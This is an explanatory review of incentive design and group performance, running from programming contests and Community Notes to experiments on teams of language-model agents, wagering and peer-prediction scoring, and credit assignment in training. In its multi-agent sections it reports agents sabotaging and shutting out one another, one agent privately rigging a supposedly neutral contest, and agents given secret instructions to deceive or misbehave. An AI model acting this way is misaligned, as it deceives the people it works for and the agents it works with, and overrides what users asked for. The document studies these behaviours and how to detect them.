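Suppose a $1,000 prize goes to one of several equally able programmers, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. If there are n programmers, each does best to spend

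1,000 × (n − 1)/n²

dollars' worth of effort. Suppose also that each has a 10 percent chance of thinking of an unusual approach that solves a problem the standard methods can't.

| Entrants | Effort per entrant | Chance that somebody thinks of the unusual approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 | 19% |
| 5 | $160 | 41% |
| 10 | $90 | 65% |
| 20 | $47.50 | 88% |

If careful work on a standard method is enough, the sponsor may prefer two entrants. If the problem needs an unusual idea, 20 entrants may be better, even though each works less than a fifth as hard as each would in a contest of two.

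In a 2011 study of 9,661 contests on the programming site TopCoder, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani found that entrants tended to perform worse when they faced more rivals, but that a larger field was more likely to include an exceptionally good solution. The drop in performance was larger on problems with well-understood solutions, while the benefit of a larger field was greater on more uncertain problems, such as those that drew on several areas of knowledge. The researchers had no data on hours worked, so they had to infer from scores that people were trying less. They also didn't randomly assign the number of competitors. People who enter programming contests for fun may respond to rivals differently from a company's employees.

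In a later experiment, published in 2015, Boudreau and Lakhani tested when contest entrants should be allowed to see one another's code. They randomly assigned 733 programmers to different disclosure rules in a two-week contest to speed up the analysis of immune-system genes, with $6,000 in prizes. Under open disclosure, programmers could study and reuse one another's code during the contest, while under closed disclosure they saw it only at the end.

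Fewer people took part under open disclosure than under closed disclosure, and they put in less effort, presumably because rivals could use whatever they discovered. They also tried a narrower range of approaches. Yet their solutions were better, since programmers could build on the best code so far. Open disclosure suits problems where the early leaders have chosen a promising approach. If they have chosen a bad one, the whole crowd may follow them, and we can't tell how often that happens from a contest about a single problem.

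Some schemes reward people for improving work that others have started. *Using Prediction Markets to Incentivize and Measure Collective Knowledge Production* (Maillart and Sornette, 2014) describes four university courses in which students wrote project pages together and traded shares in the projects. For every ten words a student added to a project, they earned 100 course dollars' worth of its shares, which was two shares at a price of 50 or half a share at a price of 200. Students therefore had a reason to work on projects they thought the market undervalued. The instructor's final marks determined what the shares were worth, so inflating a bad project was risky.

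The market predicted the instructor's marks fairly well, and students spread their work over many projects. But some wrote hundreds of times more than others, and nobody had much reason to edit the pages into a coherent report. Rewarding students by the word may have discouraged cutting. All four courses used the scheme, so Maillart and Sornette couldn't tell whether students would have written less, or worse, for ordinary grades.

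### Ratings that need agreement between opponents

Community Notes lets volunteers attach corrections to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and X displays it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to get its own notes displayed by outnumbering the other.

The program predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

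μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a baseline common to all ratings, and iᵤ is rater u's tendency to be generous. The program gives each rater a position fᵤ and each note a position fₙ based on who tends to agree with whom. Raters' positions often correspond to the political left and right, although the program receives no information about politics. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for which side likes it. In the basic version of the system, X displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

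Suppose μ is 0.5, raters are equally generous, and their positions are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 all call a note helpful, and ten at −1 all call it unhelpful. The program can fit every rating with fₙ at 0.5 and iₙ at zero, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at +1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for those at −1. Because iₙ is zero, the note stays hidden even though 90 percent of raters called it helpful. If 95 percent of raters on each side call another note helpful, its iₙ is 0.45 and it appears. The real program also pulls all these numbers toward zero, so a few ratings aren't enough to make a note appear.

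Nobody earns money for writing or rating notes. New members may only rate notes, and they earn the right to write them when their ratings match the verdicts the notes eventually receive. Like simple peer prediction, this rewards people for agreeing with others, so a rater who guesses a note's verdict can do as well as one who checks its sources.

The notes that appear are mostly accurate. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* checked 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97 percent were entirely correct. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90 percent of the 1.76 million notes submitted since 2021 had never been displayed. Some deserved to be hidden, and others may have been correct notes on subjects about which the two sides couldn't agree. The *JAMA* study didn't check hidden notes, so it can't be used to estimate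 how many were correct.

Notes also tend to arrive late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received a note with posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared. Reposts fell by 46 percent once a note was attached, but by only about 12 percent over a post's whole life, because most of the spreading happened before the note appeared. Waiting for ratings from both sides protects against bias but delays the notes. The comparison may also miss differences between the two groups of posts, since raters are likely to agree most readily about the most obvious falsehoods.

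Coordinated raters can block notes more easily than they can promote them, because a note appears only if raters on both sides support it. In simulations published in 2025, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues found that bad actors making up 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. Members of a group could also pose as opponents by rating unrelated notes in opposite ways, then all support a note they wanted displayed. The simulations show that the rule is vulnerable, but not how often people exploit it on X.

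Since 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, though people still rate them. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker (2026) had an AI system submit 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with people's notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI's notes higher. Because AI and human notes often reached different raters at different times, the researchers also looked only at raters who had judged every note on a post, and the AI's notes still scored higher.

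AI writers could make corrections faster and cover posts that volunteers don't get to. But ratings measure what people find helpful, and an AI trained on them could learn to write notes that both sides like without checking its facts more carefully. With a large number of AI notes, the same volunteers would also have to divide their attention among more notes. Li and Bakker's system added about 18 notes a day, too few to show what would happen if people had to rate everything written by thousands of such systems.

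## Experiments with teams of AI agents: when the group outperforms its members

Groups of agents are well suited to finding security flaws in software because they can search different parts of the code at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 copies of one model, all given the same prompt, searched 15 open-source projects. These agents could talk on a shared forum and review one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. Other copies worked independently, each on a section of code that Anthropic had chosen.

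With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and generated 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. But Anthropic had assigned the independent agents only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

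The group had four times the budget of the independent agents and could choose where to look, so we can't tell from the totals how much the forum helped. To find out, Anthropic would have had to let the same number of agents search anywhere without talking. The coordinating agents did build their own tools and specialize in particular kinds of flaw. But they missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, and the two searches together found 275 different flaws.

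### When agents depend on one another

When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't hurt the others' search, but agents that build a program together have to fit their work to one another's. To study this kind of work, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. Each agent proposed changes to a shared code repository, and a change counted only after someone merged it into the main version.

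The share of changes that agents merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. A high merge rate is evidence that the agents worked in an orderly way, but the games they built were all bad, with confusing controls and a pace that no person could play at.

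Agents can also fail to combine what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while facts that only one member held favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time over 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

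The agents had nothing to gain by hiding facts, so motive didn't cause the failure. They settled on what everyone already knew, like the forecasters who gave too much weight to the coin flips they had all seen. Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more might help here, but it would hurt them when a member lies. Anthropic also tested an agent that chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent.

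Competition for a shared resource caused a different kind of failure. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each extra request slightly improved the sender's chances but made the queue worse for everyone.

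Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs and began to interfere with each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or didn't end. Some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had won by force and then undone its victory.

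In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle their conflict with a speed contest. The agent working in Rust privately looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers then gave up their assigned tasks. The truce stopped the damage, but no outcome could have given every user what they had asked for. Some agents asked a person to choose instead, which was a better outcome.

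### Why similar agents add little

Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started on an early version of the fantasy game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half wrote a program for rendering light or a compiler, although they could have discussed who would do what.

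Statisticians have a standard way to work out how much such overlap costs. If n members' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent members would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten agents with a correlation of r = 0.7 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent agents. Adding more agents can't raise this number above 1/r, or about 1.43.

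| Correlation between members | Effective number of 10 | Effective number of 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Such correlation removes most of the benefit of Condorcet's large juries. With a correlation of 0.7, the jury of 101 would be right about 60 percent of the time instead of about 98 percent, no more often than a single member.

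Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this loss in debates among up to 30 copies of small language models. The copies answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. The main measure was the number of equally popular answers that would produce the same spread as the team's answers, which is one for a unanimous team and two for a team split evenly between two answers. For 30 debaters, this number was about 1.2 on hard multiple-choice questions. On hard arithmetic problems it was 1.8, compared with about 6 for 30 copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

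A low count isn't always bad, since 30 agents that all give the right answer also count as one. But the debaters were no more accurate than agents that revised alone. On the arithmetic problems, revising alone raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points from about 10 percent, and debate raised it by 16.4. Most of the benefit people credit to debate therefore seems to come from letting a model reconsider its own answer. Showing agents answers to unrelated questions left about as much variety as letting them revise alone.

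Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted the formula to older studies of human groups. In the shouting experiment, groups of six produced about as much noise as 2.2 people shouting alone, which corresponds to r = 0.35. Across three human studies the fitted values ran from 0.02 to 0.35, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for the debates. The comparison is loose, because the human figures measure output and the debate figures measure how similar the answers were. Unlike people who loaf in groups, the models did the work, and the loss came from their reaching the same answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna present the likeness to human groups only as an analogy.

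Mixing three model families helped somewhat, raising the upper limit on the effective number from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on arithmetic. But the improvement depends on the measure. Pairs in the mixed team of 30 still agreed so often on the multiple-choice questions that applying the formula directly to their agreement gives only 1.2. Larger and more capable models agreed even more than small ones, presumably in part because more of their answers were right.

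Agents also copy one another when nobody rewards them for it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Agents took turns seeing everyone else's choices and choosing again. Most models tended to pick the majority option, so small leads grew until everyone agreed. The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it even with 1,000. These are old models, and the task had no right answer. Still, the agents weren't rewarded for accuracy or agreement, so a designer can't assume that changing the rewards will be enough to stop herding.

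### Testing for emergence

A group of copies might still develop useful differences as it works. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl, who led the pooled study of intelligence in human groups, proposed a way to detect this. The test splits the information that members provide into parts, including redundancy and synergy. Two people who read the same weather report provide redundant information about tomorrow's rain. Synergy is information that only the combination provides. In the example of the two departments, if each is equally likely to choose either standard, knowing one department's choice doesn't help predict whether the product will ship on time, but knowing both is enough to tell.

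*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarizes Riedl's experiment, in which ten agents played a guessing game. They learned only whether the group's combined guess was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. Identical responses can make the group overshoot. If the total is 30 too high and all ten agents lower their guesses by 10, the new total is 70 too low.

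Riedl gave some groups plain instructions and others a different personality for each agent. A third set got both the personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Groups with plain instructions had strong synergy over time, but their members' actions weren't aligned. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, meaning that members responded to the same goal in different ways.

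Synergy is therefore evidence of emergence but not of collective intelligence. Members can interact in complicated ways and still do worse than one of them would alone, and Riedl's test doesn't compare the group with a single agent. The experiment suggests that instructions can create some useful variety among copies of one model, at least in a game this simple.

### Free-riding among language models

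Redundant agents may all be doing their share, whereas a free-rider leaves the work to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games. A model that correctly calculates its own payoff in such a game has a reason to give nothing. But better reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding, as Claude Fable 5 showed when it helped its teammates at its own expense.

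*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by having models write strategies instead of playing each move. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for a selfish one. In one game, each player either contributed 1 point or kept it, and the game doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all players. A contributor got back 0.50 points from their own contribution in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Whatever the group size, everyone ended with 2 points if all contributed and 1 if nobody did.

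Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and prompt choices of users who earned more. The table gives the share of users who ended up with group-minded prompts and the total payoff, scaled from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
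|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Averting a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Small groups do better partly by chance. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely group-minded, and its members earn enough for others to copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64. The collapse in large groups comes from the copying rule and from prompts that asked for selfishness, so it doesn't show how selfish the models are by default. The agents also couldn't talk or build reputations. But the same request produced different results from different models. In the common-fund game, groups using Gemini's selfish strategies still earned a good payoff, while groups using GPT's came close to the worst possible.

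Evidence that agents shirk inside working teams is thinner. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for it by having models trace an identification number through three linked facts in a long log. Every prompt also contained a wrong number. In some trials, the prompt said that a team of AI reviewers, which didn't actually exist, would check the answer. When the team had two or more reviewers, the prompt also said they had already agreed on the wrong number.

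With two imaginary reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 23 percent in trials that used software reports as background text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 59 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong number. Shehata and Li call the effect "cognitive loafing", but they measured agreement with a false consensus. If the models put in less effort because somebody else would check their work, accuracy should have fallen even with one reviewer who had expressed no opinion. Adding such a reviewer changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The exception was GPT-5.4 with conversations as background, where accuracy dropped from 98 to 25 percent. With software reports and five reviewers, GPT-5.4 still cited much of the right evidence in its reasoning before giving the wrong answer, which looks more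 like conformity than loafing.

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested something closer to a real shirker. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini cooked soups in a video game, and in some rounds one of them had secret instructions to misbehave. One version promised to do a job and then did something else, another took over its teammates' jobs, and a third left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. For each kind of misbehavior, teammates eventually named the culprit in at least 88 percent of rounds, but naming it wasn't enough. Teams recovered best when the same message also explained what had gone wrong in the kitchen, and often they recovered because the agent that sent the message did the missing job itself.

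Heo and colleagues also told some teams to work out who was causing any breakdown. This helped against the most damaging bad member, an agent that misplaced ingredients. But it cut output by 37.5 percent in teams with no bad member, because agents that watch one another have less time to cook soups. A designer who expects few bad members may therefore lose more by having agents monitor one another than by tolerating an occasional bad one.

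### One agent or a team for the same money

A team of five agents may answer a question better than one agent simply because it gets five tries. The fair comparison is with one model that answers five times and takes a vote. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, single answers were right 67.0 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among five agents before they debated was right 74.7 percent of the time, while the same agents were right 71.5 percent of the time after debating.

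Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reexamined that study and eight others. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated answers from one model. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than repeated answers or an agent with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the average describes these studies and not the whole field.

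Discussion has an effect that depends on how good the agents already are. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of agents is right before the round, the share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

A round of discussion makes a team more accurate only when p is below a/(a + b). If a is 20 percent and b is 10 percent, a team that is right 40 percent of the time gains 8 percentage points from a round, and one that is right 80 percent of the time loses 4.

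Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found a similar pattern on longer tasks that require tools. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a coordinator, some talked as equals, some did both, and some worked separately and had another agent combine their results. The last column of the table gives the range across these structures, as a change relative to the single agent's success rate.

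| Task | Single agent succeeds | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. To craft an object in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft, in that order. Teams divided this work among several agents and used up their budget on messages. Overall, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average than single agents.

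Kim and colleagues gave both sides the same maximum number of steps, but estimated that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. The improvement in financial analysis may therefore disappear when both sides spend the same amount of money. They also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. But this threshold depends on an estimated effect of team size that they couldn't distinguish from zero. Their results also include exceptions, such as command-line work, where a single agent succeeded only 34 percent of the time but most teams did no better.

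Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 customer service conversations with simulated customers. The team had one agent to plan and talk, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy, with a token limit based on what a single agent had used. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points, and without the limit it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

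Part of this loss may come from a design flaw, because the planning agent never saw the descriptions of the tools it was ordering another agent to use. About three-quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Using a different simulated customer also turned the tie into a 10-point win for the team. Customer service is also a poor fit for a team, because the customer can talk to only one agent, which has to pass on everything the others need.

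*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why dividing a chain of reasoning among agents can hurt performance. A message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and a summary usually contains less. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents from three model families matched or beat teams that used the same number of thinking tokens. The argument assumes that one agent can make good use of everything in its context. A team has a better chance when the material is too long or confusing for one agent to use well.

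Groups therefore have an advantage on tasks that split into parts that agents can do at the same time and combine with little extra work, such as searching for flaws in many programs or studying different aspects of a company. A team can also finish these tasks sooner, which comparisons of cost per token leave out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that talking can improve accuracy when members hold different evidence, when an outside check such as a software test rejects bad changes, or when the members are different models that make different mistakes.

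Even then, members have to use what the others tell them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, each with part of the evidence, debate which of four candidates to choose. They were right 18.2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a vote of separate agents that used nearly the same number of tokens. But random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, and agents that received messages about unrelated choices were right 24.8 percent of the time. One copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate. Anthropic's best groups also did worse than a single agent that had every fact. When the evidence fits in one agent's prompt and nobody has a reason to keep it separate, giving it all to one agent works better than asking a group to combine it.

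## Experiments that put incentive schemes on language models

Most of the teams described so far worked without any reward. Experiments with language models can use rewards in three ways: researchers can promise a reward in the prompt, use it in training, or use it only to decide how much weight each model's answer gets. A model that works harder after a promise has responded to an incentive much as a person responds to a bonus. In training, developers reinforce whatever behavior scored well, and they may never tell the model about the reward. When rewards only set the weights, a group can become more accurate even though its members answer exactly as before.

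### Letting models bet on their answers

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, describe a scheme in which each model states a probability and a stake. Once the answer is known, model i receives

πᵢ = wᵢ(sᵢ − b₋ᵢ − cwᵢ)

In this formula, wᵢ is model i's stake, sᵢ is its score under a proper scoring rule, b₋ᵢ is a score for the other models, and c is a positive constant. The group's forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by their stakes.

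A model's forecast affects only sᵢ in this formula, so honesty is best for it whatever the others do. If it expects to beat the others by A, its average payout is wᵢA − cwᵢ², which is highest when

wᵢ = A/(2c)

A model that expects to do worse than the others should stake nothing, which gives it no influence on the group's forecast. The models are in equilibrium when they all forecast honestly and choose their stakes this way. Without the last term in the payment rule, a model would do best to stake either nothing or the maximum allowed, so nobody could tell from its stake how large an advantage it expected.

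In the experiments, c was 0.5 and the score on a yes-or-no question was 1 minus the quadratic penalty. Suppose a model believes the answer is yes with probability 90 percent and expects the others to say 60 percent. It expects to score 0.91 and expects the others to score 0.82, so it should stake 0.09. A stake of 0.18 would earn nothing on average, and a larger one would lose.

The sponsor's loss is at most 0.5 points per question, however many models take part. But one version of the scheme has a loophole. If two other models with equal stakes forecast 20 and 80 percent, their scores average 0.66 whatever happens. A model with no information can forecast 50 percent, score 0.75 and make a guaranteed profit. A second version closes the loophole by scoring the others' average forecast instead of averaging their scores.

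Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly measure a model's size. For each model, they trained a small separate network that read the model's internal activity and set the model's stake. They didn't change the models themselves or tell them about the payouts. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered research questions, and one randomly chosen copy also received the abstract of a relevant paper. The table compares wagering with an equal-weight average and with a central program that could look inside every model.

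| Test | Equal-weight average | Wagering | Central program | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research, four copies, one with the abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% (with the abstract) |
| Medical exams, four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| General knowledge, four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| School science, four different models | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

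The paper's tables have no separate row for majority voting, but in the first test it would be right 63.1 percent of the time, the same as the model without the abstract. The three copies without the abstract see the same question and give the same answer, so they would always outvote the fourth. With eight copies, the equal-weight average fell to 67.2 percent while wagering stayed at 87.1.

Wagering beat the average in every test but beat the best single model only on the medical exams. Its advantage over the central program is that competing companies could use it without showing one another the internals of their models.

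Companies might not want to keep taking part, though, because all four models lost points on average on the general knowledge questions, although two of the losses were within the margin of error. A model that staked nothing would have broken even, so the learned stakes were not the equilibrium ones. The training method helps explain this, because each network learned to predict the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is never below zero. A model that beats the others by 0.2 half the time and trails them by 0.2 the other half has no advantage and should stake nothing. But its best stakes in hindsight are 0.2 and 0, so the network learns to stake 0.1 and loses 0.005 points per question.

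The experiment also could not test whether the payments keep models honest, because the models could not change their forecasts and so had no way to misreport them.

### Scoring one answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction, which rates reports by how they relate to other people's reports, to written answers. Their method needs a third model, the expert, which estimates how likely one participant's answer (the target) is before and after it reads another's (the source). The source then earns

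ln P(target's answer given the source's) − ln P(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 percent, the source earns ln 2, or 0.69, and if the estimate falls to 10 percent, it loses the same amount. The market scoring rule pays a trader for moving a price in the same way. The answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, so any exact text had a tiny probability, but the score depends only on the ratio of the new estimate to the old one.

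If the participants and experts all start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium of this scheme, and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still an approximate equilibrium when there are enough of both.

To test the scores in training, Qiu and colleagues made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They collected new answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score them. They then trained the less accurate model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy without telling the model which answers were correct. Training worked less well when it used direct judgments from a 7-billion-parameter model instead.

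Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method withstands optimization, but the test was mild. They scored the answers before training began, so the model couldn't try different answers and discover what the expert rewards. Three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so the result doesn't show what would happen if most of the answers were deceptive.

The detection test compared two copies of the same model, one told to be honest and the other to deceive. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of the questions, depending on the pairing (chance would give 50 percent). Such scores can rank models over many questions but are little help in judging a single answer.

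Larger experts were often worse at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. In the main tests, peer prediction separated the two better as the participants grew relative to the expert, and it still worked when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on the source, while an expert able to solve the problem alone learns little from it. A misleading source therefore does more damage to a weak expert's prediction and loses more points.

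The table shows a similar pattern for correctness. It gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. But size is not a reliable guide, since with one 7-billion-parameter expert the honest copy scored higher on 75 percent of questions even when the participants had only half a billion parameters. Results also varied by subject, with average scores having a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematical topics but −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions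 with known answers.

Joint deception remains a weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, two deceivers still scored below the honest participants, and results with three were mixed.

### Dividing credit when a team trains together

Developers can also train a team of models on its joint result. If every member gets the same reward, training reinforces a member's idleness or mistakes whenever its teammates succeed.

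Suppose three models look for contradictions in a set of documents. The team earns 1 point for each distinct contradiction it finds and loses 0.25 for each wrong claim. Members 1 and 2 report the same contradiction, and member 3 makes two wrong claims, so the team scores 0.5. The table shows four ways to reward the members, including difference rewards and Shapley values, which designers first used for other kinds of team.

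| Reward | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own success | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Shared team reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the first three schemes in training on an auditing task of this kind. It points out that the team reward gives a member whose claims are all wrong as much as the members who found the contradictions.

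*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values in training and claims that they rule out inflated credit and free-riding. That claim is too strong, because a member can still earn more Shapley credit by repeating a teammate's discovery than by making a smaller one of its own.

Developers of language models can sometimes find out what a team of agents would have produced without one agent's contribution, which employers can seldom do with human teams. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) covers cases where the text so far contains everything that affects what happens next. In those cases, developers can go back to just before an agent's message, substitute another message and run the rest again. If the team succeeds in 60 percent of runs with the original message and 45 percent with the substitute, the original message should get credit for the 15-percentage-point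 difference.

The difficulty is the amount of computation required. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of those 15 points would be about 7 points, and the developers would have to repeat the exercise for every message. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) makes the same point about C3, a method that estimates credit message by message. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to curb free-riding with less computation, using comparisons that often need little or no extra text from the models.

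There is still little evidence that such credit improves teams. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, and only 6 of them dealt with teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces a method called SHARP and reports average improvements of 23.66 percent over single agents and 14.05 percent over other multi-agent methods on four question-answering and research benchmarks. But SHARP combines Shapley-based credit with a reward for the team's result and another for carrying out steps validly, so these figures don't isolate what Shapley credit adds to a shared reward. To measure that, developers would have to train the same team twice and change only how they divide the reward.

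*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) reports larger effects. Its scheme charges each agent for its marginal effect on the whole system, and losses were 1.4 to 9.1 times lower than when agents free-rode. However, these agents are equations in a numerical simulation, built to follow the charges, so the results confirm the mathematics but are not evidence about language models.

### Rules and punishment in groups of models

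Groups of people often protect a shared resource by agreeing on rules and punishing those who break them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of language models would do the same in a simulated fishery. The prompts didn't include a payoff formula, so the models had to learn from what happened. In each round they chose how hard to fish, saw how some of the others had done, and could pay to punish another member. They also proposed rules in plain language and voted for one, which everyone saw in the next round.

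A run ended when the fish ran out, a member starved or 50 rounds had passed. Fish regrew fastest when the lake was half full. In a lake that could hold 100 tons, 50 tons of fish would grow by 5 tons a round in the harsh version and 15 in the rich one. Members could therefore fail by fishing too much or, particularly in the rich version, by fishing too little to feed themselves.

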